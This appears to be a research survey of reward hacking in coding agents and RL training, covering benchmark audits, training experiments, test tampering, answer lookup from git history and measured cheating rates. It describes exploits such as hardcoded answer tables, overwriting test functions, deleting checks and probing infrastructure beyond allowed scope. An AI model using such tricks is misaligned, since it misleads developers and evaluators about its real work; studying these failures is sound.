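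Many benchmarks for security repairs only check whether the input that used to crash the program still does. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* describes a Northwestern University study of 112 security bugs from 84 open-source projects. The newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash for about 90% of the bugs, but it passed the tests that the maintainers had written for the real repair for only about 61%. For one bug in PHP, a patch could stop the crash by raising an error whenever the inputs looked unusual, which also broke calls that PHP should handle. In one case, the maintainers' tests also rejected a correct repair, because the agent's test file clashed with theirs.

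### Checking a passing patch against the gold patch

A repair to a large software project is harder to test than a short function, because the repaired code may take objects or configurations as input that no simple program can vary. Rajan measured how often the tests for such repairs accept a wrong patch, using a four-step audit of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

1. A language model acted as the attacker. Along with the issue and the fail-to-pass tests, it saw the start of the gold patch (30 lines) and a warning that the exploit must not be that repair. It then proposed up to three patches that should pass the tests without solving the issue.
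2. SWE-bench's own software ran every patch that the attacker had rated at least 7 out of 10 for confidence, which showed which ones passed.
3. A script compared the changed lines of each passing patch with those of the gold patch, ignoring spacing and comments, and removed the copies.
4. For the remaining patches, a second model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. It marked each input according to whether the issue mentions that case. The script ran on the gold patch and on the attacker's patch, and any difference in the results made the patch an exploit.

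One task from Django, a Python web framework, shows why the last step is necessary. The task is to make Django convert a memoryview into the bytes it holds. A memoryview is a Python object through which a program can read binary data from a database. The test uses a memoryview that holds the word "memoryview" and checks that the word comes back.

Three of the attacker's patches passed the tests, and only running them on other data showed how they differed. The first returned the word "memoryview" for every memoryview object, so a user who requested a stored image would receive that word instead. The second read the data as text and then converted it back to bytes, which works for a word but raises an error for most images. The third converted the object to bytes with a different command from the one in the gold patch but gave the same result on every input. It was a correct repair, although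 the attacker had offered it as an exploit.

Other exploits were similarly narrow. One patch forwarded a user's security settings only if the certificate file had the name used in the test. Another, for the astronomy library astropy, applied the required change only while one of two named test functions was running.

Claude Sonnet 4, as the attacker, produced 25 passing patches across 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, every passing patch was a copy of the gold patch. On the other 11, at least one passing patch behaved differently from the gold patch, so 22.4% of the 49 tasks were hackable. Rajan then repeated the attack three times with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and three more times without showing it the gold patch.

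| Attacker | Tasks with any passing patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable on a case the issue states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, gold patch shown | 14 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, gold patch shown | 31 to 33 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, gold patch withheld | 22 to 28 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The three runs behind the 57.8% produced exploits for 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks, but not always for the same ones. Together they produced exploits for 35 tasks.

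When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the gold patch, 28 of its 91 passing patches matched it by mistake, compared with 6 of 141 when it could. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct one. The model may also have remembered some of these repairs, since SWE-bench Verified is public. A policy in training doesn't see the gold patch either, so the 32.0% from the runs without it is the more relevant figure. But unlike Sonnet 5.5 in those runs, a policy makes far more than three attempts at a task and isn't asked to avoid the correct repair.

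These rates count differences from the gold patch, but a patch can differ and still be acceptable. The table's last column is stricter and counts only differences on cases stated in the issue. A human reviewer also read the passing patches from the Sonnet 4 run and judged that 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%) had a genuine exploit. The last column can be too low. The second memoryview patch fails on binary data, which the reviewer took to be the case in the issue, but the script hadn't marked that input as stated there. The 49 tasks are the first in the dataset and come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so they aren't a random sample.

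Some papers cite this audit for a rate of 25% to 28.6%. Those figures come from its first version, of June 2026, which didn't compare passing patches with the gold patch. The November 2026 version corrects the SWE-bench figure from 28.6% to 22.4%. For R2E-Gym, a public set of training tasks, it gives 2 to 4 hackable tasks out of 16, because the stored data don't show whether some passing patches were correct.

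Hackable tasks might also inflate the scores of models that aren't trying to exploit them. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, Rajan found that solve rates were 30.9 points higher on tasks that were hackable in at least two runs than on other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of this gap exists because tasks where an attacker can get a patch to pass are also easier for everyone else to pass. A modest effect remained after accounting for this.

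Newer benchmarks have the same weakness to varying degrees. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineering hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, but a single round of attacks by Sonnet 5.5 still found exploits for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One exploit was a program that was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. The same attack by Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, another software benchmark, and on 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1.

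Tests can also accept wrong programs that models don't submit. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from the five leading models on DeepSWE and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. That count is a lower bound, because a patch was confirmed as wrong only if it showed a difference on a stated requirement and all three model reviewers called it wrong.

### Wrong repairs in training data

The same method can show what weak tests have already let into training data. For example, developers fine-tuned SWE-agent-LM-32B on the 5,016 passing attempts mentioned earlier. The tasks came from SWE-smith, which inserts bugs into working code, so the gold patch reverses the inserted bug. Rajan ran 873 of these attempts, each from a different task, alongside its gold patch. All 873 patches differed in text from their gold patches.

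Of these 873 patches, 60.7% behaved differently from the gold patch on at least one input, and 19.4% did so on a case that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed each of the 169 patches that differed on a described case, using written rules, and judged 60 of them (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong repairs. It considered the differences in 91 others harmless, for example because only the order or format of the output had changed, and was unsure about the remaining 18.

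Some of the wrong repairs were plain exploits. One patch recognized the test's random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. Another added a special case for the exact path the test checks. Others look more like incomplete work, such as a registry that loaded 400 of 589 entries. Another patch removed security checks from a login service and still passed the tests. Fine-tuning used all of these as examples to imitate.

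The main weakness of the 6.9% figure is that no person labelled any of the cases. A second review, by Claude Sonnet 5.5 without access to the first, agreed that 56 of the 60 repairs were wrong and flagged 32 more. The rate is therefore 6.4% if both reviews must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. Both reviewers and the model that wrote the test inputs belong to the same model family, so they may make the same mistakes. The 12 projects in the sample also weren't chosen at random from the 123 in the dataset. The 19.4% figure is more reliable because it comes from running the code, but it includes many harmless differences. In 15 cases the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the gold patch did.

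Two other datasets gave lower rates. In the attempts used to train a model on R2E-Gym, 16.7% of the patches differed on a case the issue describes, and 5.4% were judged wrong in the first review. In a sample from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces collection, the rate was 2.3%. Two of the nine wrong patches in that sample came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated changes, so a patch could earn full reward without addressing the issue.

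These audits show that wrong repairs earned rewards, but they don't show what the model learned from them. That requires an experiment comparing training on weak tests with training on strong ones.

### Training on weak tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang ran such an experiment on MBPP. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, with GRPO for 400 steps on the same 250 problems in every run. One arm used MBPP's original tests for the reward, about three per problem, and the other used the EvalPlus tests instead, about 105 per problem. Each arm had five runs with different random seeds.

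Zhang preregistered the main analysis, fixing it in writing before collecting the data. Under the plan, the weak tests would count as not meaningfully worse if the evidence ruled out a loss of more than 1.5 points on new problems. Zhang used the EvalPlus tests to score both arms on 128 new problems from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval.

The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points compared with the stricter ones. On held-out problems, training on the stricter tests gave a score only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Training on either set of tests improved the model by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP, so the difference isn't small because both runs failed. A developer who watched only the reward would have overestimated the model's progress, but the model was about as good as one trained on the stricter tests.

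The weak tests rewarded many programs with real bugs, not just correct programs that the stricter EvalPlus tests wrongly rejected. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the EvalPlus tests, using rules that a person had approved, and found that about half (47.57%) were truly wrong. The others had failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test, an input that the problem doesn't allow, or a time limit. The estimate started at 68.84% and fell as the rules covered more of these cases, and its 95% interval is still wide, from 36% to 61%. The same experiment with two other small models gave 45% and 63%.

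But the policy didn't learn to produce more of them. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from noise. The policy was making ordinary errors that three tests missed, and the models already made most of the same mistakes before training. Zhang sampled programs from the untrained models on 11 problems where false positives persisted. On nine of those problems, the typical wrong output made up at least as large a share of the accepted wrong programs before training as after. On the problem with the most persistent false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different, and a search for signs of deliberate exploits found none.

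The share of false positives did not grow, even though GRPO sometimes rewarded only wrong programs. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to wrong code. Zhang also trained the two other models for 800 steps and again found no growth in the share of false positives. This result is fairly firm for one of them, but for the other the experiment would probably have missed a rise of about four percentage points.

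The errors were easy to predict because they were there from the start. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model before training and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the EvalPlus tests. On training problems where this check found a weakness, 45.9% of the rewarded attempts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

The small held-out difference is an average, so it could hide losses on some problems. On the 47 held-out MBPP problems with weak original tests, the arm trained on stricter tests finished 1.6 points ahead. That comparison wasn't in the original plan, and its result depended heavily on five problems and was reversed for one of the other models. All three models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs, so the experiment provides little evidence about large agents that work on whole projects.

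### An exploit that works on every task

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a much larger effect on logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and gives each train's direction, east or west. The model must find a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The scorer applies the model's answer to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether it gives the correct direction for every train.

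An answer that lists the eastbound trains by name also passes. It contains no general rule and would fail on any new train, like a program that stores the expected outputs of its tests. To detect such answers, the researchers renamed every train and car and scored the same answer again. A list of the old names then fails, but a real rule about red cars still passes.

Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 puzzles to each model they tested. GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, produced 368 answers that passed only with the puzzle's original names, and GPT-5 produced four. GPT-5 mini produced none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at the highest. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the other models that the researchers believe were not trained with verifiable rewards produced none. Some of the answers that depended on the original names looked like general rules but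 named particular cars.

That comparison can't show that training caused the behaviour, because the researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models and the models differ in many other ways. Two open models are easier to compare. OLMo-3 32B gave no such answers, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training for longer, gave 13.

A controlled experiment provides better evidence. Researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the original scorer and the other with the scorer that renames the trains. With the original scorer, the reward and the score under renaming rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the score under renaming levelled off, and the two ended about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the renaming scorer, the two measures stayed together throughout.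 Each scorer was tested in only one run, on one kind of puzzle, but the runs differed only in the scorer and the gap was large.

### Longer programs

Both training experiments used tasks with short answers. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 tasks with much longer ones, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Coding agents repeatedly revised their programs against a set of visible tests, and a search procedure chose which version to develop further. The study did not train any models.

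The visible tests check each feature separately, and a second, held-out set checks the features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables, group rows, and filter the groups, each in its own query. A held-out test does all three in one query. The written specification requires this combination to work, and the reference solution passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

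Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a join, because the agent had written each feature as a separate piece.

The most extreme program, meant to be a C compiler, was a 2,900-line table of results that the agent had obtained by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure ranked the table higher because it compared programs only by their visible scores.

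Such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the program was a real attempt whose features didn't work together. The measure counts both as reward hacking, but a real but unfinished attempt will also do worse on the held-out tests, since combining features is harder than writing them one at a time. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits this explanation.

The gap was also larger for longer programs. For each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But length explains only about a fifth of the variation.

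Better visible tests helped in some cases. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combine features, the gap for the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but it grew by 25 points for the C compiler and hardly changed for several other tasks. An agent can learn from more tests what its program is missing, but the tests can't help if the agent is unable to write the missing part.

### Why the training results differ

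The two training experiments had conflicting results on whether a policy will learn to exploit a weak scorer. Neither varied the possible causes one at a time, so any explanation of the difference is partly conjecture.

The most plausible cause is how easily the policy could find an exploit and reuse it. In the train puzzles, the same trick of listing names works every time, and the prompt contains everything needed to do it. A reward for the trick on one puzzle makes the policy more likely to use it on the next. The false positives on MBPP came from different bugs in different programs. A reward for one of them teaches the policy little that would help it pass another problem, so these rewards don't reinforce a repeatable exploit.

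The chance of earning the reward with a correct solution probably matters too. In the MBPP experiment, about half of all attempts passed the stricter tests, so correct programs earned a large share of the reward. The released OLMo-3 7B model, however, solved only 1% of the medium puzzles and none of the hard ones. If the model in the training experiment was similarly weak, a list of names was almost the only answer to a hard puzzle that could earn any reward. GRPO also gives a very large weight to a rare success in a group.

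But a policy may not learn an exploit just because it is easy. The usual MBPP prompt shows the tests, so a policy could write a program that simply returns the expected answers, but Zhang found no sign that any did. GRPO can only reinforce outputs that the policy produces, and models of that size may almost never write such a program on their own.

A more capable model can find more exploits, as Sonnet 5.5 did when asked to look for them, but it can also solve more tasks without them. That may be why GPT-5 listed names on only four puzzles, while GPT-5 nano did so on 368. Helff and colleagues suggest that larger models mostly use the trick when a puzzle is too hard for them. If that is right, the risk is greatest when a model can find the exploit but can't do the task, which can happen at any size.

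Task length might raise the risk for the same reason. Longer tasks are harder to complete honestly, and their tests leave more behaviour unchecked. Zhao and colleagues' results fit this idea, but they come from search, and training could turn out differently. The length of training is a weaker explanation. The gap on the puzzles opened at about step 250, while the MBPP runs showed no growth after 400 or even 800 steps. However, steps in the two set-ups aren't directly comparable.

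An experiment could test the role of reachability by training copies of one model on programming problems it rarely solves, with the tests visible in the prompt in one arm and hidden in the other. If the conjecture is right, programs that store the expected answers should spread only in the arm with visible tests.

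## Agents that alter the tests or look up the answer

In the MBPP experiment, the policy could only write a program and submit it. An agent that works from a command line can also edit files, run other programs and often reach the internet, so it has more ways to earn a reward without doing the task. In the second-largest-number task, a program that stores the three expected answers passes because the tests are weak. An agent with access to the test file could instead change the expected answers to match whatever its program returns, and one that found the reference solution could copy it.

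Stricter tests would reject the program that stores three answers, but they don't help if the agent can rewrite the tests or copy a correct program. Copying is an exploit only when the designer wants the agent to work out the solution itself. Rewarding copying trains the policy to search for existing answers, which doesn't help with problems nobody has solved.

### What the agent and the scorer share

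An agent can tamper with tests or look up answers when it can reach something the scorer depends on, usually through shared files, a shared process or a network. An agent that repairs a software project needs permission to change the project's files, which often include the tests. If a scorer loads the agent's program into its own process, that program may be able to change the scorer's functions. An agent that can install packages from the internet may also be able to download a later version of the project that contains the repair. Developers can isolate the scorer from the agent, but the agent often needs some of the same access to do the task honestly.

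The simplest kind of tampering is to edit or delete the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes an environment that makes this easy, and one of its three measures of reward hacking is whether the agent edited the test files. An agent can also leave the tests alone and replace a function that the scorer calls, so that a wrong answer no longer counts as a failure. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier cases of both tampering and lookup, including frontier models that altered evaluation code while it was running and agents that replaced a chess engine with a dummy program.

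The chess case involves a program outside the scorer's own code. A test script also depends on other programs, such as the language interpreter, and an agent with enough permissions could replace one of them before the script runs. When the reward depends on speed, as in KernelBench, the timer is also part of the scorer, and code that interferes with it can make a slow kernel look fast.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied past incidents and found eight flaws that recur across agent benchmarks. They argue that designers should make benchmarks secure from the start, because frontier models exploit such flaws even when they haven't been trained on the benchmark.

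### How a policy learns to overwrite the tests

*EvilGenie* and *BAITBENCH* test finished models. *Steering RL Training*, a project advised by the researchers Neel Nanda and Josh Engels, provides an open environment for watching the behaviour develop. The policy, Qwen3-4B, solves medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a site for coding practice. Each prompt mentions the name of the function that will run the tests. A deliberate flaw lets the policy replace that function by including its own version in its solution, though the prompt doesn't mention this.

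The researchers wanted a hack that training would produce without encouragement in the prompt. They also avoided giving the model incorrect tests, because a model that changes an incorrect test may be confused about what the user wants. They counted an answer as reward hacking only if it failed the real tests but passed the tests the model had written.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. The researchers then trained it with GRPO for 200 steps, using 16 rollouts per problem. Within about 80 to 100 steps, hacks outnumbered correct solutions in every run without a safeguard against them. On the evaluation problems, the trained model hacked in 79% of its answers. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test function. The evaluation used different names for the test function, so the model hadn't just memorized one name. A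 copy trained without the flaw almost never hacked.

GRPO gives rare successes a large weight, so even behaviour this rare can become dominant. Each step used a batch of 256 rollouts, so a rate of 0.09% means about one attempt every four steps. If a hack succeeds and is the only rewarded rollout in its group of 16, its advantage is about +3.87, ignoring a small extra reward for correct formatting.

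Late in some runs, the policy gave fewer hacked answers that were also correct and more that were wrong. Once the replacement tests accept everything, correct code earns no more than wrong code, so the reward no longer helps preserve the policy's ability to solve the problem. Some hacks skipped the tests, some printed the results without checking them, and some compared the program's output with wrong answers chosen to match it.

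This result differs from the MBPP experiment, where the share of false positives didn't grow. It fits the conjecture that a policy learns an exploit when it is easy to find and works on every task. The prompt named the function, and replacing it worked on every LeetCode problem, much like listing the trains by name in the logic puzzles. But the two programming experiments also differed in model and problem difficulty, so they don't isolate the cause. In the LeetCode environment, penalizing hacks during training prevented the behaviour when the detector was accurate.

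### How a few examples can seed the behaviour

A policy that has already seen examples of tampering may not need to discover it by chance. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic game in which the player must combine a set of numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 22, one solution is 3 × 5 + 7.

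The policy receives two files and can edit both. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other contains the code that checks the answer. The policy gets a reward of 1 if the check passes after its edits. A separate program, which never affects training, checks the answer against the original numbers and target, so the researchers could count the hacks exactly.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight instruction-tuned models directly with GRPO. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, while the other six got better at the game.

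The researchers then added a common preliminary stage, fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They collected about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. o4-mini had sometimes altered the check when it couldn't find an answer, and those solutions passed too. They made up about 1.2% of the data, or roughly 190 examples.

After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. But during GRPO training, the hacking rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80% and 90%, although neither had learned to hack when trained directly. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of the time when it gave its most likely answer and 85.0% when it sampled at random. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and the rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

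The share of hacks in the fine-tuning data seems to matter more than their number. In a further experiment, each dataset had 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. After training on the 5% dataset, which had 100 hacks, Llama-3.2-3B hacked about 80% of the time, far more than it had with 190 hacks among 15,599 examples. Two 3-billion-parameter Qwen models hacked about 19% and 40% of the time with 5% hacks, and between 45% and 52% with 10% or 20%.

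The examples may also teach a particular method of hacking. In nearly all of its hacks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct removed the check, as some of the examples from o4-mini did. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through GRPO alone, changed the target to a number it could reach and never altered the check. The models also differ in size, which may help explain why they used different methods.

More than 1.2% of the solutions in the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, which developers filtered in the same way, seem to be wrong. However, many of the wrong solutions were incomplete repairs with little in common, so models may not learn a repeatable trick from them the way they did from the Countdown examples. Khalifa and colleagues also report that models that learned to hack in Countdown went on to hack ordinary programming problems from HumanEval.

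### Looking up the answer

Benchmarks built from real software repairs are especially vulnerable to lookup because the answers already exist. To create a task, the designer rewinds a project to the point just before a repair. But git, the system that records the project's changes, may still hold the later versions, including the repair. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that SWE-Bench Pro's original setup rewound the project without removing the later versions from git.

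*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning run at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. Over a weekend, its Laguna M.1 model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped 20%, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the public leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because scores on other benchmarks didn't jump. The agent had been looking up the fix in the project's git history.

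After the team removed the extra history, the agent tried to download the project from GitHub. When the team blocked GitHub, the agent searched web archives, package registries and another code-hosting site. Some of these attempts failed. Blocking GitHub was also awkward because the software that set up and scored the tasks needed it to install other packages. Agents also have legitimate reasons to use GitHub, such as reading the source code of a library that the project depends on.

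It isn't always clear what counts as cheating. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent found a published graphics program that had inspired the task but wasn't its solution. Adams and colleagues don't dismiss this as cheating, because they consider relating a new problem to a solved one an important engineering skill. They conclude that developers can no longer base rewards on the outcome alone and must also consider how the agent reached it. They don't say which training tasks taught the agent to look for answers, and it may have learned to do so on tasks other than SWE-Bench Pro, where the behaviour was found.

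Other evaluators have found the same behaviour in finished models. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful repairs on SWE-bench Pro. It might have solved some of those tasks without help, so the figure doesn't measure how much the score was inflated. Scores did fall sharply when Cursor sealed the git history and restricted internet access. NIST, the US standards agency, describes another case, in which the evaluation company Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Part of such drops may come from losing legitimate help from the internet.

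In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that this part might have held the test's answers. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself identified reward gaming as a contributing factor.

### How often agents cheat

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) was an early account of this behaviour in leading models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was running tests that included RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. It found increasingly clear cases of models from several developers exploiting bugs in its scoring code or subverting the task setup. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew users wouldn't want them, so misunderstanding the task didn't explain the behaviour.

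ImpossibleBench, by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, measures the tendency more directly. It changes the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. According to NIST's summary, some leading models cheated in a majority of cases.

By 2026, cheating could make an evaluation result almost meaningless. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes METR's attempt to estimate the length of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take humans. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate to over 270 hours. METR didn't consider either figure a robust measurement.

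UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports on cybersecurity tasks in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system. The rules limit which systems the model may attack. Every model tested sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. UK AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the model that reviewed the recordings may have missed some cheating.

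Phan and colleagues found much higher rates of cheating on CheatBench, a benchmark they built to measure it. Each task implies that the agent should do its own work, but also contains a clue that leads to a way to cheat. In one, the agent must work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file with the reference coordinates. Trying to read the file counts as cheating, but just noticing the clue doesn't. The overall rate is the average of ten categories, including sycophancy, which measures how far the model's estimates shift towards the user's views.

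| Model | Overall | Mathematical research | Creative writing | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 82% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 5% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 35% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 75% | 80% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 52% | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 100% | 5% |
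| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 100% | 15% |

The software engineering category most resembles Poolside's problem, because the agent can find the reference repair in the git history. GPT-6 Sol never looked for the repair, but it read another candidate's story in every creative writing task, so a model's behavior in one category is a poor guide to its behavior in another.

The security company Gray Swan also publishes rates in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, they range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, across 25 scenarios. Three models appear in both the tracker and CheatBench, and all three have lower rates in the tracker: 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Grok's rate is higher than Gemini's on CheatBench but lower in the tracker. Both sources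 put Opus 5.5 far below the other two.

### Why the rates vary

Part of the variation comes from what evaluators count as cheating. CheatBench counts reading even the first few lines of a forbidden file, whether or not the agent uses them or later admits to reading them. In one recording, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened them in its next action. CheatBench counts this as cheating, even though the recorded excerpt doesn't show the model using the designs.

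The cheating rates also depend on whether honest work can succeed. In several CheatBench tasks it can't, although the agent isn't told so. The checker for a jigsaw task accepts only a planted number instead of the true number of pieces. The protein checker accepts only stored sequences, and the drawing competition ranks every valid entry sixth. Phan and colleagues criticize ImpossibleBench because an agent may repair an obviously contradictory test in good faith and say so. Their own tasks avoid that confusion by hiding the impossibility, but many of the resulting rates describe agents that have failed repeatedly. Agents whose honest attempts succeed would probably cheat less, but in reinforcement learning a policy often faces tasks it can't yet solve.

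The most persistent case that UK AISI describes also involved an impossible task, this time because of a configuration error. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt triggered a security alert but did no damage.

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change how often an agent cheats. Phan and colleagues repeated a chess evaluation in which the agent could secretly consult a chess engine. The original prompt said the evaluators wanted to measure the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do through its own play. When they changed that sentence to refer to "other players", GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30% to 0%. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the drop for Astra is too large to be chance.

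They also added one of two short reminders to the CheatBench prompts. One told the agent to solve the problem itself and submit its own work, and the other just said "Don't cheat!"

| Prompt | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 46% | 37% | 75% |
| With "own work" reminder | 4% | 16% | 22% | 80% |
| With "Don't cheat!" | 3% | 13% | 17% | 59% |

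Mantas Mazeika, one of the CheatBench researchers, told IT Brew in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that developers have succeeded in making models follow instructions very strictly. That would explain why a reminder works so well on GPT-6 Astra, but not Gemini's results. Reminders have failed before, as MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) shows in its account of METR's 2025 findings. The hacking rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended. At Poolside, an explicit ban on copying solutions reduced the behaviour but didn't end it.

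Forbidding cheating in the prompt also turns the evaluation into a test of whether the model obeys a stated rule. Users rarely list every shortcut they would object to, so Phan and colleagues leave the expectation of honest work implicit in most of their tasks.

The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, can matter as much as the prompt. Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6% across nine categories with its developer's harness and 96.6% with a general one. GPT-6 Astra's average hardly changed, at 51.7% and 49.2%. A rate therefore applies to a model and its harness together, so a developer who trains in one harness can't assume the rate will hold in another.

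Agents that said they might be facing an honesty test cheated more often than the rest, in 74.6% of attempts compared with 62.3%. This doesn't show that suspicion encourages cheating, because an agent usually has to find the bait before it can suspect a test, and an agent that never finds the bait has less chance to cheat.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. NIST says more capable models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench. On matched CheatBench tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer agents did and were less likely to act on the ones they found. But UK AISI found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating, and suggests training methods matter more.

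These findings can be reconciled if capability mainly affects whether an agent can find an exploit, while training affects whether it will use one. Two versions of Claude fit this explanation. Claude Opus 5 averaged 48.8% on nine CheatBench categories, while the later Opus 5.5 cheated much less, averaging about 11%. These results don't show which change in training was responsible.

### What else a model learns from hacking

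A policy that learns to tamper with tests may also behave differently outside coding. Anthropic researchers reported evidence of this in November 2025. They fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents about reward hacks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments that the company had used for its real models. Once more than 2% of the attempts in a training step were successful hacks, scores for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what the model's developers want) rose on all six of the study's evaluations. The researchers also trained a comparison model in the same environments while discouraging hacking.

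Because the synthetic documents taught the model about the hacks in advance, this experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover them by itself in ordinary training. It does show what can follow once a model has learned them. Phan and colleagues cite two related studies. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues found that rewarding simple forms of gaming could lead a model to tamper with its own reward. In 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues trained agents in deliberately vulnerable environments, and the agents later attacked outside systems in simulated evaluations to get higher rewards.

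The way a training prompt describes the hack can change what the model learns from it. In a method called inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable or even wanted, and removes this instruction afterwards. *Steering RL Training* recounts that Anthropic found this prevented the wider misalignment in a large model. This may be because a model with permission to hack isn't learning to act against its instructions. The method was less effective at stopping the hack itself, which the scorer still rewarded during training. In the LeetCode environment, it gave Qwen3-4B only modest protection, and the results varied widely between runs.

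## Language-model judges and rubrics used as rewards

Developers often use judges and rubrics to reward work that unit tests can't grade, such as medical explanations and essays. Everything the policy writes goes into the judge's prompt, so training can find wording that the judge wrongly accepts, even though the policy can't edit the judge the way an agent can edit a test file.

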